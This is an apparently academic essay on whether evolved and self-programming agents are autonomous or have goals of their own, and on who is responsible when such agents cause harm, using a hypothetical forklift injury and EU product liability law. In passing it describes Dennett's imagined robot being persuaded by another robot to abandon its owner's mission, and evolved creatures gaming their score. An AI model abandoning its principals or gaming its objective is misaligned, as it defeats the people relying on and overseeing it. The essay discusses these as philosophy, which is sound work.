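All three test agents are autonomous in this sense, since nobody steers them during a trial. Froese and colleagues object that many artificial agents and all organisms meet such requirements almost trivially. Even a machine whose designer fixed every response in advance, such as a thermostat, can meet them.

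### Rewriting one's own program

Nivel and Thórisson set a higher standard for autonomy in *Self-Programming*. They point out that if an alien waved its tentacles in front of a Mars rover's cameras, the rover would ignore it until engineers on Earth noticed and sent new software. A rover that met this standard would write the new software itself, including a new mission.

They divide the code of such a system into three kinds. The first is active programs, which act on the world or on other code. The second is models, which describe the programs and the world and include the system's goals. The third is a record of past, present and expected states. Because the system treats programs as data, the active programs can rewrite code of any kind, including their own.

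Nivel and Thórisson built a platform for such systems and used it for Loki, a program that controlled stage machinery in live theatre for a total of 20 days and adjusted to the actors and to changes in the script. They had no opportunity to evaluate it formally. Loki started from handwritten code that included its internal drives. Its programmers prevented it from rewriting those drives, so it could change how it worked but not its goals.

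Koza's ant and the corridor robot can't reprogram themselves. The evolutionary algorithm changed their lineages between trials, but each individual kept the program or weights it started with. The coding agent edits code, but it produces a modified copy and leaves the parent unchanged. It also doesn't change its foundation model or its benchmark.

### Maintaining oneself

Froese and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system produces and maintains itself. Behavioural autonomy includes acting without supervision, pursuing goals and behaving reliably when conditions vary. The standard example of constitutive autonomy is a living cell, whose chemical processes make the enzymes and membrane that keep those processes going and separate the cell from its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and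 Francisco Varela called this organisation autopoiesis, or self-production. Nivel and Thórisson adapted the idea to software by replacing the chemicals with programs that produce and modify other programs, and for this reason they distinguish self-programming from behavioural autonomy.

No current robot has constitutive autonomy, according to Froese and colleagues, and few if any other artificial agents do. When Koza's ant finds no food, its program stays on the disk undamaged. Floreano and Mondada's later robot, which learned to return to its charger, comes a little closer, but it can't make or repair any of its parts.

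Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, explain why recovering from a disturbance isn't enough for an agent to have goals of its own. A candle flame recovers from a small puff of air, but it only reacts. A cell keeps itself from bursting by spending energy to pump ions across its membrane, and its own internal organisation controls the pumping. Moreno and colleagues think artificial evolution has usually fallen short because the experimenter supplies the goal, and the agent's behaviour has no connection to the conditions that keep it in existence.

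Another obstacle is that the experimenter decides in advance what counts as one agent, because an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to score and copy. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, tried to avoid this by evolving parts and then looking for a self-maintaining whole. Two identical components, each controlled by a three-node network, moved along a line and could sense only whether they overlapped. The score was the distance from their starting positions at which they made contact, so a successful pair had to find each other and then travel together in one direction.

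The evolved components moved back and forth across each other as they travelled. When the researchers replaced one component with a recording of its earlier movements, the other moved past it and the joint pattern never formed. The pattern therefore existed only while each component responded to the other. Froese and Di Paolo still concluded that the pattern lacked constitutive autonomy, partly because it had nothing outside itself to interact with.

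Living things can also maintain themselves without having goals, or have goals that don't help maintain them. An oak maintains itself, but few people think it has goals in the way a dog does. A soldier may pursue a goal that is certain to kill them. Some philosophers hold that only a being that can perish has anything at stake, and so any reason to act. If they are right, none of the test agents can have goals of its own. But this view needs an argument that a goal must ultimately serve survival, and the soldier's case is hard to reconcile with that claim.

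### Acting for a goal

A reasonable minimal test for having a goal is whether an agent keeps working towards the same result and changes its methods when they fail. The coding agent passes because, when a repair fails the software tests, it reads the error message and tries another. Koza's ant is a doubtful case. It looks right and left when the trail gives out, which resembles searching, but it repeats that routine forever on an empty grid. The corridor robot turns away from walls without keeping track of any result it has yet to reach.

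| Meaning of "autonomous" | Koza's ant | Corridor robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrites its own program | No | No | Partly |
| Maintains itself | No | No | No |
| Acts for a goal | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| The goal is its own | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputed |

The last two rows can differ because the coding agent normally gets its goal from its instructions. If a user gives it different software to repair, it works just as persistently on that.

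### Boden's three dimensions

In *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), the philosopher Margaret Boden lists three dimensions on which a creature can be more or less autonomous.

One is how much its behaviour depends on its own history as well as on its present surroundings. Boden takes an example from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who argued that an ant's erratic path across rough ground results from simple reactions to one obstacle after another. Koza's ant behaves in much the same way. The coding agent ranks higher because it can draw on logs of its earlier attempts.

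Boden's second dimension is how far the mechanisms that control a creature arose by themselves instead of coming from outside. She describes simulated robots whose evolved networks, without anyone planning it, lost their connections to the robots' whiskers when eyes were enough for the task, and sometimes to one of the eyes as well. This dimension gives evolved agents their best claim to being more autonomous than designed ones.

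However, the claim depends on what "self" means in "self-generated". The search produced the mechanism over many generations, and the individual robot received it complete, just as it would have received a handwritten network. If "self" means the lineage, the mechanism is self-generated, but lineages don't act for goals.

The last dimension is how far a creature can reflect on its controlling mechanisms and change them in light of wider concerns. Boden points out that a genetic algorithm can modify a system's rules, but does so through mutation and selection, much like biological evolution, whereas many people regard conscious deliberation as central to human autonomy. Coding agents that rewrite themselves have narrowed this gap since she wrote. They read a record of a failure, propose a cause and edit their code accordingly, which looks more like deliberation than mutation does, whether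 or not it is conscious. But they deliberate about methods, and in the experiments so far, no agent could reject the benchmark.

### The argument from undesigned goals

The argument that evolution can produce a technical subject is usually brief. A designed machine's goals are its designer's, nobody put an evolved agent's goals there, and so they are its own. To be valid, it needs two further premises, which are 1 and 4 below:

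1. An evolved agent acts for goals.
2. The goals of a designed machine are its designer's.
3. Nobody put an evolved agent's goals into it.
4. If an agent acts for goals that nobody put into it, those goals are its own.

The first premise is true of at most some evolved agents, because selection can favour a result that the agent itself does not aim at. Karl Sims's creatures evolved to topple over because selection favoured speed and falling made them fast, but they were not trying to go fast.

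The second premise confuses the designer's own goals with the goals the designer gives the machine. The designer of a chess machine may want money or a prize, while the machine works towards checkmate. Checkmate is the designer's goal only in the sense that the designer gave it to the machine. Parents and teachers also give people goals, and people often make those goals their own. If a goal can come from somebody else and still belong to the one who acts on it, a designed machine might be a technical subject too, and evolution would not be special.

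The fourth premise is the weakest. Nobody gave a river its tendency to run to the sea, but the river doesn't have a goal of its own. The premise is doubtful even for agents that do have goals. Suppose an engineer breeds an agent to walk, and it pursues something else. The engineer didn't choose the new goal, but neither did the agent, because the goal arose by accident in the search. If a goal were an agent's own merely because nobody chose it, an agent would own its goals more fully when its engineer wrote a worse fitness function, which is implausible.

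### Design at one remove

The usual objection to the third premise is that the engineer's choice of fitness function is an indirect form of design. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, gives a detailed version of this objection. She mainly disputes the assumption that autonomy in artificial life differs from autonomy in living things only in degree. She argues that if this were so, the same kinds of explanation should fit both.

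Many philosophers of biology explain what an organism's trait is for by its history. A butterfly's colour pattern is for avoiding predators because earlier butterflies with that pattern survived by avoiding them. On this account, a trait can have a purpose that nobody intended. Popa argues that no similar explanation is available for artificial life, because each behaviour traces back to something researchers wanted.

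Popa's main case is the xenobot. An evolutionary algorithm designed bodies in simulation for tasks such as moving and transporting objects, and researchers then built these bodies from frog embryo cells. The researchers hoped that others would use the method for jobs such as delivering drugs inside the body. Popa concludes that the goals belong to the experimenters, even when a xenobot carries out its task without help.

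Popa also considers an algorithm that selects programs automatically. An evolved program could then seem to have a history much like the butterfly's, since its ancestors survived because of what their traits did. She replies that the ancestors survived by meeting a criterion the programmer had set, so the whole process is part of the programmer's design.

This reply is strongest when the result meets the criterion and the criterion matches what the programmer wanted. It is weaker for Sims's falling creatures, because he set the score but hoped for walking. It hardly applies to Tierra, where nobody wrote a score, although Ray did build the world and the first program. Even a well-chosen fitness function only determines which candidates reproduce, and doesn't write a goal into any of them. Any two of the engineer's purpose, the scoring rule and whatever the agent aims at can differ. The third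 premise is therefore sometimes true, but it is a matter of degree.

Popa discusses an objection based on domesticated animals. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma had argued that large milk yields helped cows survive and reproduce through humans, and that one could equally say that cows domesticated humans by favouring adults who could digest milk. Popa answers that only the humans had intentions, and that breeders modify traits that natural selection has already shaped.

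She is right that human intentions make the two histories different, but a trait's history doesn't settle whose goal it now serves. A retriever's eagerness to fetch comes largely from breeders who wanted help with hunting, yet it seems as much the dog's own as its hunger. When the dog fetches a stick on a beach, no hunter's purpose is involved. The eagerness is presumably the dog's own because of something about the dog, such as the way the eagerness persists without orders and competes with the dog's other desires. An artificial agent might have or lack those features whatever its breeder intended.

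### Dennett's robot

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, argues against the idea that an artefact can have only the purposes people give it. Philosophers use the word intentionality for the way a thought or symbol is about something. On the view Dennett opposes, human thoughts have original intentionality, while an encyclopaedia or a computer has only the intentionality people give it by using it.

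The simplest example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When its coin detector accepts a coin, it enters a state that means "quarter" only because the owners use it that way. If someone moves the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same state comes to mean that the local coin is present, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Dennett then imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years, so the person builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find power, foresee dangers, and bargain or form alliances with robots guarding other sleepers. Since nobody will be awake to instruct it, it must set its own intermediate goals, some of which may take a century. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon its owner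 and take up a different mission.

Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived purposes must say that this robot merely behaves as if it decided and planned. Dennett replies that humans are in the same position. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes bodies as survival machines that evolution built to preserve genes. People can pursue interests that don't help copy their genes, as when they use contraception, but they exist only because their bodies served to copy genes. If an agent that was built to serve another's purposes can have only derived purposes, then human purposes derive from genes, which have no thoughts. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed this suggestion, given that the biology behind it is uncontested.

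Dennett acknowledges that the two cases differ, since the robot's builder had foresight and natural selection has none. Popa would presumably give this difference a lot of weight. But it is hard to see why a creature's goal should be any less its own because someone wanted the creature to have it. For example, if it turned out that a breeder had intended humans to love their children, parents would not love their children any less.

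Dennett's comparison is good evidence that derived goals can still be one's own. It does not support the argument from undesigned goals, because an engineer designed Dennett's robot from start to finish. If that robot can become a subject, an agent does not need to have evolved to become one. The comparison also assumes a robot far more capable than anything people have bred so far, and Dennett's opponents can answer that its abilities would not be real thought.

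### Can learning make the difference?

The philosopher Fred Dretske took a middle position in letters that Dennett quotes. He thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it when it was first built. In his view, engineers can give it only assigned functions, but once it has learned from its surroundings, its internal states can have functions that come from its own history.

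By this standard, Koza's ant and the corridor robot would not have goals of their own, because they learn nothing during their lives. An agent that builds up its own memories might have them, even if a person wrote its first program.

Dennett reports Jerry Fodor's objection that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between a learning period and a later period in which the meaning is fixed. Nothing clearly marks the end of learning. Dretske's position also implies that unlearned behaviour has no such meaning for the animal. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything, but Dennett thinks the act still has a point for the cuckoo. If he is right, learning isn't necessary for having purposes, though it may help make a purpose belong to an individual as well as to its species.

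### The zygote argument

A thought experiment about free will tests whether a planned origin matters. In the zygote argument, which the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 2006, a goddess named Diana lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. Because she can calculate the future, she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, that will grow into a man named Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates carefully, decides for his own reasons to do something, and brings about the event. The argument then runs:

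1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. Where freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no important difference between Ernie's origin and that of an ordinary person in such a universe.
3. So nobody in such a universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

Some philosophers reject the first premise because Ernie reasons as well as anyone and Diana never interferes after the start. Others reject the second because Diana's intention seems to make a difference that causes without any intention behind them do not.

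Both groups can agree that Ernie has goals, even though they disagree about whether he is free and responsible. Diana planned his life in far more detail than any engineer plans an evolved agent. An engineer who chooses a fitness function usually can't foresee even the general design that will win. If Ernie has desires of his own despite Diana's plan, choosing a fitness function is hardly enough to prevent an evolved agent from having them.

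The comparison also counts against the argument from undesigned goals. If the second premise is true, replacing Diana with blind causes doesn't make Ernie any freer, so the lack of a planner wouldn't make an evolved agent freer either. Ernie also has goals because he has a human mind, which is assumed in the story, whereas an evolved agent's capacity for goals has to come from something else.

### A reward that nobody wrote

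The agents simulated in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) had something closer to values of their own. They lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and places to hide. They died if they ran out of energy or a predator killed them, and they reproduced once they had stored enough energy. Like Tierra, the simulation had no fitness function.

Each agent had two small neural networks. An evaluation network turned the agent's current situation into a number that represented how good it was. The agent inherited the weights of this network and kept them for life. An action network chose where to move. The agent inherited only its starting weights, and learning then changed them. The signal for learning at time *t* was

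*r*ₜ = *E*(*s*ₜ) − *E*(*s*ₜ₋₁),

where *s*ₜ is the agent's situation and *E* is its inherited evaluation. Suppose that an agent rates its situation at 0.3, steps towards a plant, and rates the new situation at 0.7. The signal is +0.4, so the agent becomes more likely to make the same move in similar situations. An agent whose inherited network rated plants as bad would learn to avoid them, and would probably starve before it had any offspring.

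Ackley and Littman compared how long populations survived. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest. Those with only learning lasted nearly as long, and those with only evolution died out much sooner. This is probably because a good evaluation is easier to find by chance than a good set of actions. An agent that happens to rate food as good can learn how to reach it, whereas an agent that can't learn must be born with the right movements.

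In one long run, the genes for evaluating food at first changed slowly, a sign that selection was removing harmful mutations. Later, the genes for inborn responses to food became more stable than the evaluation genes. By then, descendants were born with behaviour that their ancestors had needed to learn, so their evaluations mattered less. This is the Baldwin effect, in which learning steers evolution even though what an individual learns does not enter its genes.

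Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call an inherited evaluation of this kind a motivation system. They give pain as an example from nature, since many things that damage an animal also hurt, and the animal tends to avoid them. They argue that learning is useful only if such a system evolves along with the behaviour it evaluates.

An evolved evaluation fits the third premise better than anything else so far. Ackley and Littman wrote the learning rule and built the world, but they did not decide what an agent should rate as good. The evaluation is also part of the individual, so two agents with different evaluation networks would learn different habits in the same place. An agent could not revise its evaluation, but people can't decide to find sugar unpleasant either.

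The evolved evaluation is hard to call a goal because it strengthens or weakens actions that the agent has already taken. Nothing in the agent predicts which action would raise the evaluation and chooses it for that reason. The evaluation is therefore more like a trainer inside the agent than something the agent pursues. A better candidate would combine an evolved evaluation with the ability to foresee and compare outcomes, and to look for another route when the preferred one is blocked.

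Today's coding agents are nearly the opposite, since they can plan and change their methods but get their goals mostly from instructions. Any lasting tendencies they have, such as refusing to write harmful software, probably come mainly from the training of the foundation model, which the evolutionary search leaves unchanged. To test whether a search had produced a lasting goal, researchers could remove the benchmark, vary the instructions, and check whether the evolved agents still worked towards one result that their ancestors had ignored. They would also have to block the usual route to that result to rule out mere habit.

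### Agency, consciousness and standing

Even an agent that passed such a test might not be conscious. Agency concerns what a system does and why, while a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Either can exist without the other. A newborn baby can feel pain long before it can plan, and a coding agent may pursue a goal for hours without feeling anything. In Ackley and Littman's agents, a low evaluation played part of the role that pain plays in animals, but this is very weak evidence that agents with only a few dozen weights could feel pain.

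Whether an agent has moral standing is a separate question from whether it has goals. A being has moral standing if its interests count morally for their own sake. Many philosophers think this requires the capacity to suffer or enjoy things, in which case goals alone would not be enough. Others think that sufficiently rich agency might be enough, even without consciousness.

The word "autonomy" also causes confusion here. Kant held that autonomy is the ground of human dignity, but he meant governing oneself by reason, which is far more than working without supervision. Cardoso and Pereira, in *The emergence of artificial autonomy*, object that Kant's tradition divides the world too sharply into ethical agents and mere things, and that children, people with severe mental illness and intelligent animals don't fit the division. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and place the simple game-playing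 programs they study near the bottom of the scale. On their view, a program could have some autonomy without thereby having the dignity Kant had in mind.

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies qualify without being conscious, and most countries exclude dogs, which are almost certainly conscious. A legislature could therefore make an evolved agent a legal person for practical reasons, such as deciding who pays for damage, even if the agent had no goals of its own.

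## Who answers for what an evolved agent does

When a machine injures someone, people usually hold its operator or its manufacturer responsible. According to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), the operator is responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, because the operator can learn enough from the manual to control it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

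Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, among which he includes the products of genetic algorithms and genetic programming.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict everything the machines will do.
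3. So no maker or operator had enough control to be responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.
4. The machines cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either face it or stop using such machines, and he does not consider stopping realistic.

The first premise fits ordinary judgements. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver who has her car checked regularly and drives carefully, but loses a wheel without warning. She is not to blame for the damage. Matthias leaves the fourth premise mostly unstated, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that the argument depends on it.

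For the second premise, Matthias describes an office tower whose elevators learn by trial and error how to serve changing traffic. They have to make mistakes to improve. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this delay.

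### From coder to creator

Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. A conventional programmer writes every statement and can find and correct any error. The designer of a neural network chooses its layout but cannot read what it has learned. Someone who uses a genetic algorithm still defines the symbols that encode its solutions. With genetic programming, according to Matthias, the designer loses "even this minimal amount of control", because the search produces the program. He sees the programmer as having changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". His later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), develops this idea and proposes five criteria for holding a machine legally responsible.

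Matthias's argument overstates what the engineer loses in genetic programming. The engineer still defines the symbols by choosing the functions and terminals, and also writes the fitness function. The finished program may be easy to read, as the program for Koza's ant was. Many evolved agents also stop changing before anyone uses them, so their makers can test the exact program they will sell. The argument applies better to an agent that keeps rewriting itself at the customer's site.

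*Robot Evolution* uses the term "second order engineering" for a similar change, in which people build an evolutionary system that builds the robots. But it concludes that safety and ethical concerns should become design rules for the people who build the evolutionary system, so a creator's duties would differ from a coder's without being fewer.

### A warehouse accident

Suppose a company evolves a program to drive robotic forklifts. The fitness function counts pallets delivered in a simulated warehouse and subtracts a large penalty for hitting anyone. The winning program completes 3,000 test shifts without an injury, and the company sells it in a fleet of 200 forklifts. Some months later a worker kneels to pick up a dropped scanner, a posture that none of the tests had included. The program treats the low, still shape as a pallet, and the forklift drives into the worker and breaks her leg.

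The company could not have foreseen this particular accident. Nobody wrote a rule about low shapes, and an engineer who read the program might not have realised that one of its rules would apply to a kneeling worker. The tests showed that the agent kept scoring well in familiar conditions, but not how it would behave in others.

It could have foreseen much more about the breeding method. If everyone in the simulation stood or walked, a program that recognised only upright people lost no points. *Robot Evolution* uses the term maladaptation for the general danger that selection for a task produces behaviour that helps with the task but harms people. Its examples include robots that take houses apart for the stones. Anyone who breeds agents professionally should know about this danger.

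The company could also have worked out how little it could conclude from its tests. After 3,000 shifts without an injury, the true rate could still plausibly be almost one injury in 1,000 shifts. With the 200 forklifts each working two shifts a day, that would mean an injury every two or three days. The true rate was probably much lower, but the company could not have known that from the tests alone.

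Matthias argues that statistical knowledge does not resolve the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators perform well does not prevent a particular error. He is right that the company could not have used statistics to predict when or where a forklift would hit someone. But statistics were highly relevant to its decision to sell 200 forklifts after so few tests.

Courts can also find a harm foreseeable even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns were an obvious risk of leaving the lamps where children could reach them, and the House of Lords held the employer liable. Similarly,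 a company that could not foresee the dropped scanner could still foresee that a forklift evolved in simulation might fail to recognise a person.

The gap argument is therefore weak if the company was careless. A careful company would have tested people in many postures, added an emergency stop that evolution could not alter, and introduced the forklifts gradually. If an accident still happened, it would be much harder to find anyone to blame.

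### Paying without being to blame

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that makers often cannot predict what a learning robot will do. They add that even a mathematical guarantee that a machine will rarely be wrong does not limit how disastrous its mistakes may be.

They reject the first premise as a general rule. Moral blame may require control, but the law has long made people such as parents, pet owners, and factory owners whose workers cause damage pay for harm they did not control. A producer who expects to profit from an activity can fairly bear its costs, so the forklift company should pay for the worker's injury even if it could not have predicted the accident.

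The example of parents is weaker than the others, because the parents Marino and Tamburrini mention failed to supervise or educate their children properly and so were at fault. The argument from profit is better because it applies even to a careful company, though it establishes only who should pay, not whether anyone deserves blame.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsible" has several meanings, so the conclusion that nobody is responsible combines several problems. In the warehouse case, their four kinds of responsibility raise different questions:

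| Kind of responsibility | Question after the accident |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Does anyone deserve blame for the injury? |
| Moral accountability | Can the people involved explain their decisions to the worker? |
| Public accountability | If a public agency approved the forklift, can it justify that decision to citizens? |
| Active responsibility | Before the accident, did anyone accept a duty to look for dangers like this one? |

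On culpability, they dispute the third step, which infers a lack of responsibility from unpredictability. A manager who knows that a vehicle is not predictable enough and puts it on the road anyway can be culpable for that decision. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate issue and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But the decision to sell is probably what the injured worker most wants someone to justify, so the issue is hardly separate for her.

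Blame can still be hard to assign when many people make small mistakes. One engineer may have set the collision penalty too low, another may have left kneeling people out of the simulator, and a manager may have approved the release in a hurry. Each mistake may seem too small to make the person who made it culpable for a broken leg. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations had this problem long before machines could learn.

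Compensation alone does not solve the problem of responsibility, because a rich company may find it cheaper to pay for injuries than to prevent them. One proposal is to design the whole system, including its human part, so that at least one person understands what the technology can and cannot do and knows that they may have to answer for it. For an evolved agent, that person would need to understand how the evolutionary process can go wrong, even if nobody could fully explain the program it selects.

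Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that some gaps in culpability will occur. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was culpable, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. The same could be true of the careful forklift company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is still unclear what reasonable precautions are for AI, and that engineers should not set the standard alone.

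### Is anything missing?

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) denies that a gap exists. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises the reasoning. If people can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. For example, people don't think responsibility is missing when lightning strikes, even though nobody is responsible for it. Tigard therefore disputes the inference from nobody being responsible to a responsibility gap. He also thinks some kinds of responsibility may be appropriate for some machines.

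*Find the Gap* (2024) quotes Tigard's argument that people often hold others to account to help them learn from mistakes, not because they deserve to suffer. A forklift whose program no longer changes would learn nothing from being blamed, but the engineers could learn from the accident and add kneeling people to the tests for the next generation.

The comparison with lightning also fits the warehouse badly, because nobody chose to create the lightning, whereas the company chose to put forklifts among workers and made money from them. The worker can reasonably demand an explanation from the company even if it was careful. Tigard (2021) himself accepts in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* that there are often good reasons for someone to take responsibility even when they are not to blame.

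Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) develops this thought, arguing that such cases involve too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and the parents can demand that he explain what happened and what care he took. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

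On this view, the first premise is false even for moral responsibility, because someone can be answerable without having had control. In the warehouse case, the engineers, testers and managers may all owe the worker an answer. That answer could be an honest account of how they bred and tested the evolved program, without a detailed explanation of the program itself, which is useful when nobody fully understands the design.

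Kiener describes his argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Someone could reply that the driver owes the parents kindness, which is not a form of responsibility. But general kindness does not explain why the parents seem entitled to an answer from the driver in particular. It is also unclear how much a tester must contribute to an accident to count as having caused it.

### Gaps that may be welcome

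Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but disputes that every gap is bad. Some choices are tragic, in that every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor may have time to save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old one, but not both. Making the choice puts a heavy psychological burden on the doctor, and handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Handing it to a machine could reduce the burden, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

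Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and the warehouse accident is not such a case. The forklift did not have to choose between two workers, and better tests might have prevented the injury.

An evolved agent may also be a poor way to escape tragic choices. If a forklift sometimes had to hit one of two people, the engineers would make much of the tragic choice themselves before the first candidate ran, when they decided how many points to subtract for each kind of collision. Danaher acknowledges that the design of some autonomous systems makes the burden of tragic choices heavier.

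### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new rules on product liability are close to Marino and Tamburrini's approach. Under Directive 2024/2853, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which it was unclear whether software counted as a product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), the new directive covers embedded and stand-alone software, including AI systems.

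According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive concerns damage to people, not companies. The injured worker could therefore claim, but the warehouse's owner could not use it to recover the cost of broken shelves. Matthias's executive could not claim for the missed meeting either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The original 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have required courts to consider, among other things, foreseeable use and misuse and any "ability to continue to learn after deployment". The final directive also takes learning after sale into account. Under its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour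 causes. The law thus treats unpredictability as a risk the manufacturer has chosen to take, whereas Matthias thought it would excuse the manufacturer.

People in warehouses often kneel, so a court would probably find the forklift defective no matter how many tests it had passed. If the program were too complex for the worker to reasonably prove the defect, the court could in some circumstances presume that the forklift was defective.

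Foreseeability still matters in one defence. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The defence would probably not help the forklift company, because a single test with a kneeling person could have revealed the fault. It might help if the fault appeared only in circumstances that no known method of testing could have found.

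The new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. A forklift sold earlier stays under the old rules, but the preamble treats a product that continuous learning has substantially modified as newly placed on the market. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the worker would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

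### Electronic persons

Another way to avoid a gap is to make the machine itself liable, which would overturn the fourth premise by law. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in an October 2020 resolution on AI liability the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality. The 2024 directive places liability on businesses.

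An electronic person could pay only with money that someone had given it. If the forklift company put a small sum in each forklift's account, and the law let victims claim only from that account, the company could limit its losses while keeping its profits. Danaher reports a similar concern, that autonomous machines may help people avoid their duty to compensate those they harm. Compulsory insurance would guarantee payment without making the forklift a person.

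Evolved agents also make it hard to decide which agent is the person. The 200 forklifts run identical copies of one program, so they could count as one electronic person or as 200. If an agent rewrites itself and its modified copy injures someone, the law would have to decide whether the victim can claim the parent agent's money. Knowing whether the agent's goals were its own would not settle either question. Legislators could require an owner to register and insure each lineage, but then the owner would pay, as under ordinary liability.
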